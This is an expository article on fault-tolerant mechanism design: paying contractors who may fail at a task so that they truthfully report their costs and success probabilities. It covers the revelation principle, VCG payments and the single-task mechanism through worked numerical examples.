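# Truthful reporting and individual rationality when payment depends on whether a task succeeds

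## Buying work that may fail from agents who know their own reliability

Mechanism design is a branch of economic theory about choosing rules for people or firms who hold private information and act in their own interest. Auctions are its best-known subject. A seller does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, but a well-chosen auction gives the bidders a reason to reveal it. The same methods apply when a firm invites contractors to bid for a job. The firm's rules for picking a winner and setting the price affect whether the bids are honest.

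Classical mechanisms for buying work assume that whoever wins the job will finish it. Real contractors sometimes fail, and they may know better than the buyer how likely that is. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a film company that keeps hiring PoorRender Ltd to render its images. PoorRender is cheap, but it often lacks the staff to finish and knew this before it bid. Price alone is a poor guide in such a case. In another of the paper's examples, a data centre that costs £10 and always delivers may be a better choice than one that costs £5 and succeeds one time in ten.

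The buyer needs to know each contractor's cost and chance of success, and has to ask the contractor for both. This raises the questions of whether the buyer can set payments so that each contractor does best by reporting both truthfully, and whether a truthful contractor will want to take part, given that it may do the work, fail and lose money.

*Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2002) posed the problem in this form at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The journal version, *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008), added several theorems and the proofs that the conference paper had left out. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) studies contractors who privately know the same two numbers and whose effort the buyer cannot observe.

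### The model

The buyer, called the centre, places a value V on the completed task and gets nothing from a failed attempt. Each contractor, called an agent, privately knows its type, which consists of the cost c of attempting the task and the probability p that its attempt succeeds. With several tasks, a type contains a cost and a probability for each one.

An agent bears the cost of attempting the task whether or not it succeeds. The main example in the 2002 paper is a network of flights, where airlines carry an object from one place to another. An airline that loses the object or delivers it after the deadline has still paid for the flight.

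Events run in this order:

1. Each agent privately learns its type.
2. Each agent declares a type to the centre. The declared type, written with a hat as (ĉ, p̂), may be true or false.
3. The centre assigns the task and gives each agent a contract, which is a rule fixing the agent's payment for each possible outcome.
4. The chosen agent attempts the task and bears the cost.
5. Everyone sees the outcome, and the centre pays according to the contracts.

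A mechanism here is the rule that determines the assignment and contracts in step 3 from the declarations in step 2. The centre fixes it in advance, so agents know how their declarations will affect what they get. A payment can be negative, in which case the agent owes the centre a fine.

The centre may also decide that no agent is worth hiring. Porter and colleagues represent this option with a dummy agent whose cost and success probability are both zero. Giving the task to the dummy means leaving it undone, which always yields zero.

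The model makes three strong assumptions. The agent who gets the task makes a full effort, so any failure is bad luck rather than a decision to save the cost. Each agent knows its own p exactly. Nobody disputes whether the task was completed, so the outcome can be written into a contract. Ramchurn and colleagues object to the last two. PoorRender might sincerely think its images are good enough for a feature film while the film company disagrees, and then even an honest report of p would mislead the buyer. However, neither the centre nor the agents need to know how costs and success rates are distributed among contractors in general, though economists often assume that they do. The centre can therefore start out knowing nothing about the agents it is dealing with.

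An agent's utility is its payment minus its cost. Write r(1) for the payment its contract promises on success and r(0) for the payment on failure. The expected utility of an agent that attempts the task is then

p · r(1) + (1 − p) · r(0) − c.

The p and c in this formula are the agent's true values. A false declaration can change whether the agent gets the task and under which contract, but it cannot lower the cost of the work or make success more likely.

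In one example from the 2008 paper, a contractor has a cost of 100 and a success probability of 0.8, and its contract pays 200 on success and nothing on failure. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60, but its realised utility, meaning what it has gained or lost once the outcome is known, is 100 after a success and −100 after a failure.

Porter and colleagues assume that all participants are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their expected utility. A risk-neutral contractor would be equally happy with the contract just described or a certain gain of 60. This assumption is convenient but not always realistic. Nisan points out in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that people are often risk averse and will give up some expected gain for more certainty. A large firm with hundreds of contracts may be close to risk neutral because its good and bad luck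 will roughly average out, but a small contractor that could not survive a loss of 100 will not be.

### Three agents and one task

Both versions of the paper use the same small example. The completed task is worth V = 210 to the centre, and three agents could attempt it.

| Agent | Cost c | Success probability p | Centre's expected value, pV | Expected welfare, pV − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 105 | 75 |
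| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 210 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 189 | 129 |

Expected welfare is the centre's expected value from the task minus the cost of the attempt. Payments cancel out of this total because an agent receives whatever the centre pays.

Expected welfare is highest when agent 3 does the work, although agent 1 is the cheapest and agent 2 the most reliable. Agent 3 costs 30 more than agent 1 but raises the chance of success by 0.4, which is worth 84 to the centre. Agent 2 costs 40 more than agent 3 and raises the chance of success by only another 0.1, which is worth 21.

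The best choice depends on V, the value of the task. If V is below 60, no agent is worth hiring. Agent 1 is best between 60 and 75, agent 3 between 75 and 400, and agent 2 above 400, where its extra tenth of reliability over agent 3 justifies its higher price. Since the centre knows V and the agents know their types, neither side can work out the best assignment alone.

The best choice of agent also depends on the centre getting only one attempt. If agent 1 could keep trying until it succeeded, it would need two attempts on average, at a total cost of 60, and expected welfare would be 150. Agent 3 would reach about 143 under the same rule, so agent 1 would be the right choice. Porter and colleagues mention repeated attempts as a possible extension, but in their basic model the centre assigns each task once.

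### How this differs from an ordinary procurement auction

In an ordinary procurement auction, also called a reverse auction, agents bid on cost alone. In the standard version that Nisan describes, the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid the second-lowest bid. Agents have no reason to misstate their costs, because an agent's bid determines whether it wins but not how much it receives. An agent that bids above its true cost risks losing a job that would have paid more than the work costs, and one that bids below its true cost risks winning a job that pays less than the work costs.

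With the three agents above, agent 1 would win this auction with its bid of 30 and receive 60. All three would bid honestly, but the job would still go to the agent that fails half the time. Expected welfare would be 75, which is 54 less than if agent 3 did the job.

The natural repair is to ask agents for their success probabilities as well, and to pick the one with the highest declared value of pV − c. The trouble is that an agent's success probability p changes what the centre receives, whereas its cost c falls on the agent. In an auction where every winner finishes the job, the centre gets the same V whatever the contractor's costs. Porter and colleagues identify this as the key difference from standard mechanism design, where a type affects only how an agent ranks the possible decisions. Here the type also affects what happens after the decision.

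This gives agents a reason to exaggerate. As Ramchurn and colleagues observe, declaring a higher probability raises the value the centre expects without changing the agent's cost. Agent 1 could overtake agent 3 by declaring any success probability above about 0.76. If it declared 1, the centre would estimate the welfare from hiring it at 180, but the true figure is 75.

Standard theory has a general method for getting honest reports, though it does not settle the matter. The second-price auction is the simplest case of a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after the three economists who developed the idea between 1961 and 1973. In a VCG mechanism, the centre makes the decision with the highest total declared value. It then pays each agent the value that everyone else gets from that decision, according to their declarations, minus an amount the agent cannot influence. This payment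 plus the agent's own value equals the total value for everybody, less a constant. Each agent therefore does best when the total is as large as possible, which it achieves by reporting truthfully.

The argument works when each participant's value depends only on the decision and that participant's own private information. Nisan calls these private values, and notes that most of the results in his survey do not hold in general without them. When tasks can fail, the centre's value does not meet this condition, because its gain from having agent 1 do the work depends on agent 1's success probability, which only agent 1 knows. If the centre calculated this gain from agent 1's own declaration and paid agent 1 accordingly, agent 1 could raise its pay just by claiming to be more reliable.

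Porter and colleagues kept VCG's principle that each agent should have a stake in total welfare, but made payment depend on whether the task succeeds.

### Four goals

They judge a mechanism by four goals.

- Truthfulness: declaring its true type is a best response for every agent, whatever the other agents declare.
- Individual rationality: a truthful agent's expected utility is at least zero.
- Centre's rationality: the centre's expected utility is at least zero when the agents are truthful.
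- Efficiency: the centre chooses the assignment with the highest expected welfare.

Individual rationality requires only that an honest agent not lose money on average over success and failure, so the agent can still lose money when an attempt fails. The centre's guarantee in the 2008 version also holds only on average, while the 2002 version required that the centre's utility not fall below zero under any outcome.

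Efficiency depends on truthfulness in a way the other two goals do not, because the centre wants the best assignment given the agents' true types but can only calculate with the types they declare. In the example, it will give the task to agent 3 for the right reason only if it sees the figures 75, 110 and 129.

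## Why it is enough to study mechanisms that ask agents for their types

In the model of Porter and colleagues, each agent declares its whole type once, and the centre then assigns the task. A real buyer could instead haggle over several rounds, hold an auction, publish a price list, or ask everyone for a price and then ask only the lowest bidders for their track records. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that such a protocol could be arbitrarily complicated, but their theorems cover only direct mechanisms, in which declaring a type is the only move an agent makes before it receives an assignment and a contract.

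By the revelation principle, we lose no generality by studying only direct mechanisms, which ask agents for their types. A dominant strategy is a way of taking part that is best for an agent whatever the other agents do. If every agent has one under some protocol, then there is a direct mechanism that leads to the same assignments and contracts, and in which declaring the truth is a dominant strategy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, credits the first version of this result to Gibbard in 1973.

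The principle is especially useful for proving impossibility. If no truthful direct mechanism meets a certain set of goals, then no protocol with dominant strategies meets them either, however many rounds it has. The impossibility theorems in the 2008 paper therefore apply to all such protocols, although their proofs deal only with mechanisms that ask agents to declare their types.

### The proof when tasks can fail

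Porter and colleagues take the principle from a textbook. The proof is short, but one step needs care when payment depends on success.

Take any protocol in which each agent has a dominant strategy for every type it might have. Write s(θ) for the dominant strategy of type θ. It is a complete plan for taking part, including how to respond to anything that happens along the way. Once all the agents have acted, the protocol ends with an assignment and a contract for each of them. The centre can replace it with the following direct mechanism:

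1. Each agent declares a type θ̂.
2. The centre plays the strategy s(θ̂) on that agent's behalf.
3. The centre hands out the assignment and contracts with which the protocol would have ended.

Now consider an agent whose true type is θ and who is thinking of declaring θ′. Write U(a, b; θ) for the expected utility of an agent with true type θ when it follows strategy a and the others follow strategies b. Declaring θ′ in the direct mechanism gives the agent exactly what s(θ′) would have given it in the original protocol. Since s(θ) is dominant there,

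U(s(θ), b; θ) ≥ U(s(θ′), b; θ) for every θ′ and every b.

The agent therefore gains nothing by lying, because it could always have behaved like an agent of type θ′ in the original protocol but had no reason to.

The comparison of utilities needs care because the protocol ends with a contract, not a fixed price. The θ after the semicolon is the true type on both sides of the inequality, so the agent values every contract at its true p and c, whatever it has declared.

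Suppose the protocol gives agent 3 a contract that pays 100 on success and fines it 110 on failure. Agent 3 succeeds with probability 0.9 and has a cost of 60, so its expected utility from the contract is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19. An agent in the same position with agent 1's true type could get this contract by declaring agent 3's type, but it would still succeed only half the time, at a cost of 30, and its expected utility would be 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 110 − 30 = −35.

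The centre therefore has to give the agent the contract itself rather than its expected value, which for agent 3 is 79. An honest, risk-neutral agent 3 would be indifferent between the contract and a certain 79. But if the centre paid the expected value, the agent with agent 1's type could declare agent 3's type, collect 79, spend 30 on the attempt and make a profit of 49. The proof does not cover this altered mechanism, because no strategy in the original protocol would have given that agent a certain 79.

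Individual rationality also carries over to the direct mechanism if agents could stay out of the original protocol and get zero utility. A dominant strategy is at least as good as staying out, so it gives every type an expected utility of at least zero, and a truthful agent in the direct mechanism gets the same contract. If the original protocol forced agents to take part, perhaps because they were departments of one firm, the direct mechanism would still be truthful, but an honest agent might have negative expected utility. The centre's expected utility and the expected welfare also stay the same, because every combination of true types leads to the same assignment and contracts.

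### An auction in which nobody states a cost or a probability

Suppose the centre does not ask the three agents for any figures. It offers a standard contract under which the agent receives V = 210 if the task succeeds and nothing if it fails, and pays a fee in either case. The fee starts at zero and rises steadily. Agents can leave at any time, and the last one remaining gets the contract at the fee reached when its last rival left.

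With a fee of k, an agent's expected utility from the contract is pV − c − k. The highest fee the agent can afford is therefore pV − c, which is also the expected welfare from hiring it. Agent 1 leaves at 75 and agent 2 at 110. Agent 3 would have stayed until 129, so it wins at a fee of 110. It receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and owes 110 if it fails, and its expected utility is 129 − 110 = 19.

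Leaving when the fee reaches pV − c is a dominant strategy. While the fee is below 129, agent 3 gets zero by leaving and cannot do worse by staying, because it can still leave later. Once the fee has passed 129, it can win only at an expected loss. Both points hold however the other agents behave.

The centre has found the best agent without any agent reporting its cost or success probability. It has learned only the level at which each loser left and that agent 3's expected welfare is at least 110. It could not distinguish agent 1 from an agent with a cost of 9 and a success probability of 0.4, which would also have left at 75.

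To build the equivalent direct mechanism, the centre asks each agent for ĉ and p̂, calculates the fee p̂V − ĉ at which such an agent would leave, and runs the auction on paper. The agent with the highest p̂V − ĉ gets the task. Let F be the highest value of p̂V − ĉ among the other agents, or zero if none of them has a positive value. The winner's contract is then

r(1) = V − F on success, and r(0) = −F on failure.

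If no agent has a positive value, the centre leaves the task undone. The same would have happened in the auction, because nobody would have stayed once the fee rose above zero. Porter and colleagues call this rule SingleTask.

Ordinary auctions come in similar pairs. Marginal Revolution's *Mechanism Design for Grandma* (2007) matches the English auction, in which bidders call out rising prices, with the sealed second-price auction. Researchers often look for the best direct mechanism first and then, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences puts it, "translate back" to a more realistic indirect one. A centre could likewise work out SingleTask first and then run it as a rising fee.

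### Weaker kinds of equilibrium

In some settings agents have no dominant strategies. The same construction works for weaker kinds of equilibrium, but truthful reporting in the direct mechanism is then only an equilibrium of that weaker kind.

In an ex post equilibrium, an agent's strategy is best whatever types the others have, provided they follow their equilibrium strategies. The proof then needs the inequality only for the strategies b that the others use in equilibrium. The resulting direct mechanism is ex post truthful, meaning that each agent does best by declaring its true type as long as the others do too. Porter and colleagues use this weaker version when one agent's task depends on another's success.

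In a Bayesian equilibrium, a strategy only has to be best on average, given what the agent believes about the others' types. Suppose the agents submit sealed offers of a fee, and the agent with the highest offer wins and pays that fee. Agent 3 would gain nothing by winning at 129, its expected welfare, so it offers less, by an amount that depends on what it expects from its rivals. If everyone knows that each agent's expected welfare is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200, independently of the others', there is an equilibrium in which each of the three agents offers two thirds of its own expected welfare, so agent 3 offers 86 and wins.

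In the direct version, the centre asks for types and charges the winner two thirds of its declared expected welfare. Reporting truthfully is a best response on average. But if agent 3 knew that its rivals would declare 75 and 110, it would declare slightly more than 110 and pay about 73 instead of 86. The centre also needs to know what the agents believe, because the two-thirds fraction is derived from those beliefs. Dominant strategies and ex post equilibria do not require such knowledge.

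### Choosing from a menu

A truthful direct mechanism is also equivalent to a menu of contracts. If the other agents' declarations are held fixed, each type an agent could declare leads to an assignment and a contract, and these pairs form the menu. When the mechanism is truthful, an agent who reports its type gets the item it likes best, so the centre could instead show the agent the menu and let it choose. Conversely, a centre with a menu can ask for the agent's type and pick the best item on its behalf. Neoh, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Public Health Referrals*, attribute this equivalence, known as the taxation principle, to a 1985 paper by Rochet.

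In the example, agent 3's menu has two items. It can attempt the task, receiving 100 if it succeeds and paying a fine of 110 if it fails, or it can do nothing and receive nothing. Agents 1 and 2 face a worse menu because agent 3's declaration sets their fee at 129. If they attempted the task, they would receive 81 for success and pay a fine of 129 for failure. Attempting it would be worth −54 to agent 1 and −19 to agent 2, so both do nothing. An agent uses its own declaration to choose an item from its menu, but cannot change the menu. Porter and colleagues use this fact in one of their impossibility proofs.

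Neoh and colleagues apply menus to a related problem. A public-health programme gives participants vouchers for recruiting people they know to take an HIV self-test, and only the participants know how many people they are likely to recruit. Suppose someone who takes q vouchers earns q units of reward if every voucher leads to a referral, and nothing otherwise. A participant who would recruit five people with probability 0.2 and six with probability 0.8 takes five vouchers, because five bring a certain reward of 5 and six bring 4.8 on average. The programme learns something about the participant's chances from this choice without asking for a probability.

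### What the principle leaves open

The revelation principle guarantees that a truthful direct mechanism exists whenever a suitable protocol does, but a particular direct mechanism may still give agents a reason to lie. In a simple case that Porter and colleagues describe, attempts cost nothing, and the centre hires the agent with the highest declared p̂ and pays it a fixed sum if it succeeds. Every agent then declares a probability of 1, and the centre's tie-breaking rule decides who is hired. The principle still applies, but in the truthful mechanism it produces, the centre ignores all declarations and follows the tie-breaking rule. Agents then have no reason to lie, but the mechanism is useless for finding the most reliable one.

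Asking for full types may also be impractical, since with ten tasks a type consists of twenty numbers. An agent that declares its exact costs also has to trust the centre not to use them in next year's negotiations, which a model of a single transaction leaves out. The rising fee avoids some of this because the winner never reveals how much more it would have paid. Menus can be demanding too. Neoh and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes where the best menu needs four different contracts. They also prove that finding the best menu is strongly NP-hard even when nobody can recruit more than nine people, so there is probably no efficient general method.

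Another gap is that truth-telling may be only one of several equilibria. In SingleTask, suppose agent 2 declares a cost of zero and certain success, while agents 1 and 3 declare that they would certainly fail. Agent 2 wins at a fee of zero. Agent 3 could win only at a fee of 210, with an expected loss of 81. No agent gains by changing its declaration, yet the task goes to the wrong agent. This equilibrium is not very plausible, since agents 1 and 3 would lose nothing by telling the truth and might gain if agent 2 did something else. The problem is more serious in mechanisms where honesty is best only if the others are honest.

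Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, studies mechanisms that may have several Bayesian equilibria. The principal, the counterpart of the centre, summarises all the payoffs these equilibria could bring in a single value. A cautious principal might use the worst payoff, and an optimistic one the best. Whitmeyer proves that restricting the search to truthful direct mechanisms is harmless in every environment if and only if the principal uses the best. Economists already knew the "if" half, and the new "only if" half means that anyone who relies on the revelation principle in every environment is assuming that agents will play the equilibrium most favourable to the principal.

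The proof starts from a game between two agents, each of type 0 or 1 with equal probability, who report their types. Each gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium that gives the principal the highest possible payoff, but both lying is also an equilibrium, and it gives the principal less. Whitmeyer then gives each agent one extra message and chooses the payoffs so that sending it is always better than lying. Once lying is ruled out, telling the truth is better than sending the extra message, so only the good equilibrium is left. No direct mechanism can achieve this, because it has exactly as many reports as types and the good equilibrium uses all of them, which leaves no extra message to rule out lying.

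If the principal does not know how types are distributed, truthful direct mechanisms can do strictly worse than others, even if the principal is optimistic. Whitmeyer finds environments where this happens with two or more agents who each have at least two possible types. The agents in these environments know the distribution, but a direct mechanism asks only for their types and so does not use that knowledge. The dominant-strategy version of the revelation principle still holds because it does not depend on agents' beliefs.

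Money can remove the unwanted equilibria. Whitmeyer considers a principal who can set payments freely and knows the distribution of types, which are independent across agents. If a mechanism has an equilibrium in which every type is willing to take part, the principal can get as close as desired to its payoff in that equilibrium by using a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful, and the agents are still willing to take part. The direct mechanism adds payments that average out to zero for every report when the other agents are truthful, but not when they lie. A centre that pays for results could plausibly use something similar, but it would have to know the distribution, and truthful reporting would be guaranteed to be best only on average.

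### Hidden effort

The proof assumes that an agent has nothing left to decide once it holds its contract. This assumption fails when the centre cannot see whether the agent makes an effort, because the agent then makes that decision and the centre cannot make it on the agent's behalf. Myerson extended the revelation principle to this case in 1982, and *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) restates the result. The agent reports a type, and the centre chooses its own part of the arrangement and recommends an action. It is enough to consider mechanisms in which the agent does best by both reporting its type honestly and following the recommendation.

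Leaving out randomisation, write r(θ) for the contract that follows a report of θ and a(θ) for the recommended action. The condition is then

U(r(θ), a(θ); θ) ≥ U(r(θ′), a′; θ) for every report θ′ and every action a′,

where U is the agent's expected utility given the contract, the action and its true type. The condition covers an agent that lies and disobeys at the same time, and checking for each separately can miss this.

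Suppose the centre faces one agent, which has either agent 2's type or agent 3's and can secretly skip the work. Skipping costs nothing and always leads to failure. The centre wants to hire the agent only if it has agent 3's type, and offers that type 75 on success and 5 on failure. If the agent has agent 3's type and reports it honestly, it expects 8 from working and 5 from skipping, so it works. If it has agent 2's type and reports it honestly, it gets no contract and earns zero. If it has agent 2's type but claims agent 3's, it loses 25 by doing the work, which costs it 100, but earns 5 by skipping it.

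### Evidence that limits what an agent can report

The proof also assumes that every agent can declare any type. If contractors must show a licence to claim they have one, those without a licence cannot make that claim. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied agents whose true type limits the messages they can send, and found that the revelation principle can fail.

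In *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, Strausz (2017) works through their example, which has two outcomes, A and B. Every type of agent prefers B.

| True type | Reports it can make | Outcome the principal wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | A |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | B |
| 3 | 3 | B |

The principal can get what it wants by giving B only to agents who report 3. Type 1 cannot report 3, so it gets A. Type 2 can, and it gets B by lying. In a truthful mechanism, a report of 2 would have to lead to B. But type 1 can also report 2, so it would get B too. The principal therefore succeeds only with a mechanism in which type 2 lies.

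When agents cannot make every report, the argument for the revelation principle can fail at the step where the centre plays a strategy on the agent's behalf. If type 1 claims to be type 2, the centre would play type 2's strategy and report type 3, which type 1 could not have reported itself. The general reason, given in *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), is that it matters both which types an agent can imitate and which types those can imitate in turn. The principle still holds if the possible reports are nested, so that an agent that can pass for type 2 can also pass for any type that type 2 can pass for. According to *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020), this "nested range condition" is both necessary and sufficient. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that, without the principle, finding the best mechanism is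 NP-hard even when there are only two outcomes and all types have the same preferences.

Strausz restores the revelation principle by treating the evidence as part of the outcome. Agents may claim any type, but each claim requires a particular piece of evidence. For example, an agent that claims to be type 2 must produce the message 3. Type 2 can do this but type 1 cannot, so type 1 gains nothing by claiming to be type 2, and honest claims lead to the outcomes the principal wants.

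The success or failure of a task differs from evidence of this kind. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026) distinguishes evidence that rules out types from information that arrives only after the allocation, and a task's result is information of the second kind. An agent with a success probability of 0.5 can declare 0.9, and neither a success nor a failure would prove it wrong. A single attempt can refute only a declared probability of 0 or 1, and even then the result comes after the declaration and affects only what the agent receives. Every type can therefore make every declaration, so the ordinary proof still applies.

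Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study a case closer to this one. After the agent reports its type, the principal gives it a pass-fail test. The agent's true type determines its chance of passing if it tries, but it can also fail on purpose. Any type can claim to be any other. They build on Myerson's result to show that the principal need only consider mechanisms in which the agent reports truthfully and tries to pass. If the original mechanism requires the agent to fail on purpose, the principal can instead ask it to try and treat a pass as a failure. A contractor's attempt at a task resembles such a test, except that attempting the task costs c, while trying to pass the test is free.

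## Paying for results instead of declared reliability

When attempts cost nothing and the centre pays a fixed prize for success, every agent declares p = 1, because none can lose by getting the task. Porter and colleagues note in the 2002 paper that the same temptation to exaggerate arises under any rule that never fines an agent. Costs do not remove it. In the example with V = 210, all three agents would expect a profit from attempting the task if the prize were 150, so they would all exaggerate to get it.

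A more careful centre might apply the VCG formula to the declared figures. Let W*(−i) be the highest expected welfare achievable without agent i, calculated from the other agents' declarations. It is zero if none of them is worth hiring. The centre gives the task to the agent i with the highest p̂V − ĉ and pays it p̂V − W*(−i), whether or not the task succeeds.

Ramchurn and colleagues show how this fails with an example in which V = 300.

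| Agent | Cost c | Success probability p | Expected welfare, pV − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.9 | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 1.0 | 100 |

If everyone is honest, agent 2 gets the task and receives 270 − 100 = 170, for a profit of 20. Now suppose agent 1 declares p = 1. The centre expects a welfare of 200 from hiring agent 1, so it gives agent 1 the task and pays it 300 − 120 = 180. Agent 1 spends 100 and gains 80, whereas it would have gained nothing by being honest. It fails half the time, but this does not affect its pay. The centre pays 180 for an attempt that is worth 150 to it on average.

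Agent 2 also has a reason to exaggerate, since declaring p = 1 would raise its payment from 170 to 200. If all three agents declare p = 1, agent 1 wins because it has the lowest cost, and it receives the second-lowest cost, 150. This is the same outcome as in an ordinary procurement auction that ignores reliability.

In *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2016) argue that truthful reporting fails because payments depend on reported success probabilities instead of true ones. In their example, a courier certain to fail at its leg of a delivery can still profit by declaring a success probability above one half. Their remedy is to pay agents for what they do instead of what they report.

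### The single-task mechanism

Porter and colleagues keep the VCG formula but replace p̂V, the value the centre expects based on the agent's declaration, with the value the centre actually gets, which is V after a success and zero after a failure. The resulting rule, SingleTask, is the same one the rising-fee auction produces, with W*(−i) as the fee. The winning agent i receives V − W*(−i) if it succeeds and −W*(−i) if it fails, and the other agents receive nothing.

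In the example from Ramchurn and colleagues, agent 1 still wins the task by falsely declaring p = 1. It still receives 180 if it succeeds, but it now owes 120 if it fails.

| How the centre pays agent 1 after the lie | On success | On failure | Average payment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From declared probabilities | 180 | 180 | 180 | 80 |
| Single-task mechanism | 180 | −120 | 30 | −70 |

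An honest agent 2 still receives 170 on average, since it receives 200 with probability 0.9 and pays 100 with probability 0.1. For honest agents, the two rules differ only in how much risk the agents bear.

The mechanism becomes simpler in two special cases. If every agent is certain to succeed, the winner receives V − (V − c′) = c′, where c′ is the second-lowest declared cost. This is the ordinary second-price procurement auction, with V as the most the centre will pay. If attempts cost nothing, the winner receives V − p̂′V on success and −p̂′V on failure, where p̂′ is the highest probability of success that any other agent declares. The winner's expected utility is (p − p̂′)V, so an agent wants the task only if its true probability of success, p, is greater than p̂′.

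With V = 210 and the three agents introduced at the start, agent 3 receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. Its expected utility is 19, the difference between the 129 it adds to expected welfare and the 110 the centre could have had without it, but it still loses money if its attempt fails.

### Why no lie helps

The expected utility of a winning agent i is

p(V − W*(−i)) + (1 − p)(−W*(−i)) − c = pV − c − W*(−i).

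The p and c are the agent's true values, and W*(−i) depends only on what the other agents declare, so the agent's own declaration does not appear in the formula. It can change whether the agent gets the task, but not what the task is worth to the agent.

If the agent tells the truth, it gets the task when pV − c is greater than W*(−i), which is also when the task is worth having. There are three ways a lie could turn out:

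- Overstating: an agent with pV − c below W*(−i) claims to be better than it is and wins. Its expected utility falls from zero to a negative number.
- Understating: an agent with pV − c above W*(−i) claims to be worse than it is and loses. It gives up a positive expected utility and gets zero.
- No change: the lie leaves the assignment as it was. The agent's contract and expected utility are the same as if it had been honest.

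If pV − c equals W*(−i), winning and losing are both worth zero, so the agent cannot gain by lying in that case either.

The table gives some declarations that agents 1 and 3 could make while the others are honest.

| Agent | Declared p̂ | Declared ĉ | p̂V − ĉ | Gets the task | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 0.9 | 60 | 129 | yes | 19 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 60 | 150 | yes | 19 |
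| 3 | 0.8 | 60 | 108 | no | 0 |
| 1 (honest) | 0.5 | 30 | 75 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 30 | 117 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 30 | 180 | yes | −54 |

If agent 1 wins the task by lying, its contract carries a fee of 129 and it expects to lose 54. It would expect the same loss from any lie large enough to win, including a declared probability of 0.76, which is just enough. The loss also equals the drop in total expected welfare, because hiring agent 1 yields an expected welfare of 75, while hiring agent 3 would have yielded 129.

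This holds even if the other agents lie. If agents 2 and 3 both claim to be so bad that neither seems worth more than 50, agent 1 can win at a fee of 50 by telling the truth, and it expects to gain 25. If agent 3 instead claims to be worth 200, agent 1 does best to lose, and it will lose if it tells the truth. The others' lies may lead the centre to choose the wrong agent, but agent 1 cannot gain by lying too, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

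Porter and colleagues prove this with a slightly different argument that also works for several tasks. An agent's expected utility equals total expected welfare, calculated from its own true type and the others' declarations, minus a term it cannot influence. The agent therefore wants the centre to choose the assignment that maximises this welfare, which the centre does if the agent declares its true type.

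### Why the contract must have this form

If the centre wants truthful declarations and an efficient assignment for every possible type, and pays losers nothing, it has almost no freedom in setting the payment for success and the fine for failure.

Agent 3's best rival is worth 110, so an efficient centre must hire an agent in this position if its pV − c is above 110 and must not hire it if its pV − c is below 110. An agent slightly above 110 must be willing to take agent 3's contract, or it would lie in order to lose, and an agent slightly below 110 must be unwilling to take it, or it would lie in order to win. The contract must therefore give an agent at exactly 110 an expected utility of zero.

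Two types on the line are enough to determine both payments. One has p = 1 and c = 100, like agent 2. It never fails, so r(1) − 100 = 0, which gives r(1) = 100. Another has p = 0.9 and c = 79, so

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × r(0) − 79 = 0,

which gives r(0) = −110. These are the payments in agent 3's contract.

In general, an agent is on the line when c = pV − W*(−i). Its expected payment must equal this cost, so

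p · r(1) + (1 − p) · r(0) = pV − W*(−i)

for every p that occurs on the line. Both sides are straight lines in p, so if they agree over a range they agree everywhere. At p = 1 they give r(1) = V − W*(−i), and at p = 0 they give r(0) = −W*(−i).

A smaller fine would benefit unreliable agents most, because they fail most often, even if the centre lowered the reward to match. Suppose the centre halves agent 3's fine to 55 and reduces the payment for success to about 94, which leaves agent 3's expected utility at 19. An agent with a success probability of 0.5 and a cost of 10 would expect to gain about 9 from this contract, whereas it would have expected to lose 15 under the original one. It would therefore lie to get the job, even though hiring it would bring an expected welfare of only 95, compared with 110 from agent 2.

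So far the argument has assumed that the centre offers every winner the same contract, given the other agents' declarations. The contract could also vary with the winner's own declaration, but only at the ends of the range of p. Let h(p) be the most that an agent with success probability p can expect to receive by choosing among the winning declarations. The agent wants the task if h(p) exceeds its cost, and the centre should hire it if pV − W*(−i) exceeds its cost, so h(p) must equal pV − W*(−i). Each contract gives an expected payment that is a straight line in p. If an agent chooses a contract, its line must touch the line pV − W*(−i) at that agent's p without rising above it at any nearby p. Between the ends of the range, this is possible only if the two lines coincide. At the ends they can differ. For example, the centre could set a heavier fine for an agent that declares p = 1 and then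 fails, because an honest agent of that type never pays it.

If the centre is willing to pay losers, it can add any sum to an agent's payment, win or lose, as long as the sum depends only on the other agents' declarations. The difference between winning and losing stays the same.

Cai, Mahdian and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Markets for Daily Deals*, use the same comparison to find which goals a truthful auction can serve. In their model, a website chooses one merchant's coupon to show to a customer. Each merchant privately knows v, how much it values having its coupon shown, and p, the probability that the customer buys. The website wants to choose the merchant with the highest v + g(p), where g(p) measures the customer's benefit. Cai and colleagues prove that a truthful auction without randomisation can do this if and only if g is convex, meaning that its graph is straight or curves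 upwards. Setting v = −c and g(p) = pV turns their problem into the centre's. The graph of this g is a straight line, so a truthful auction can achieve the centre's goal.

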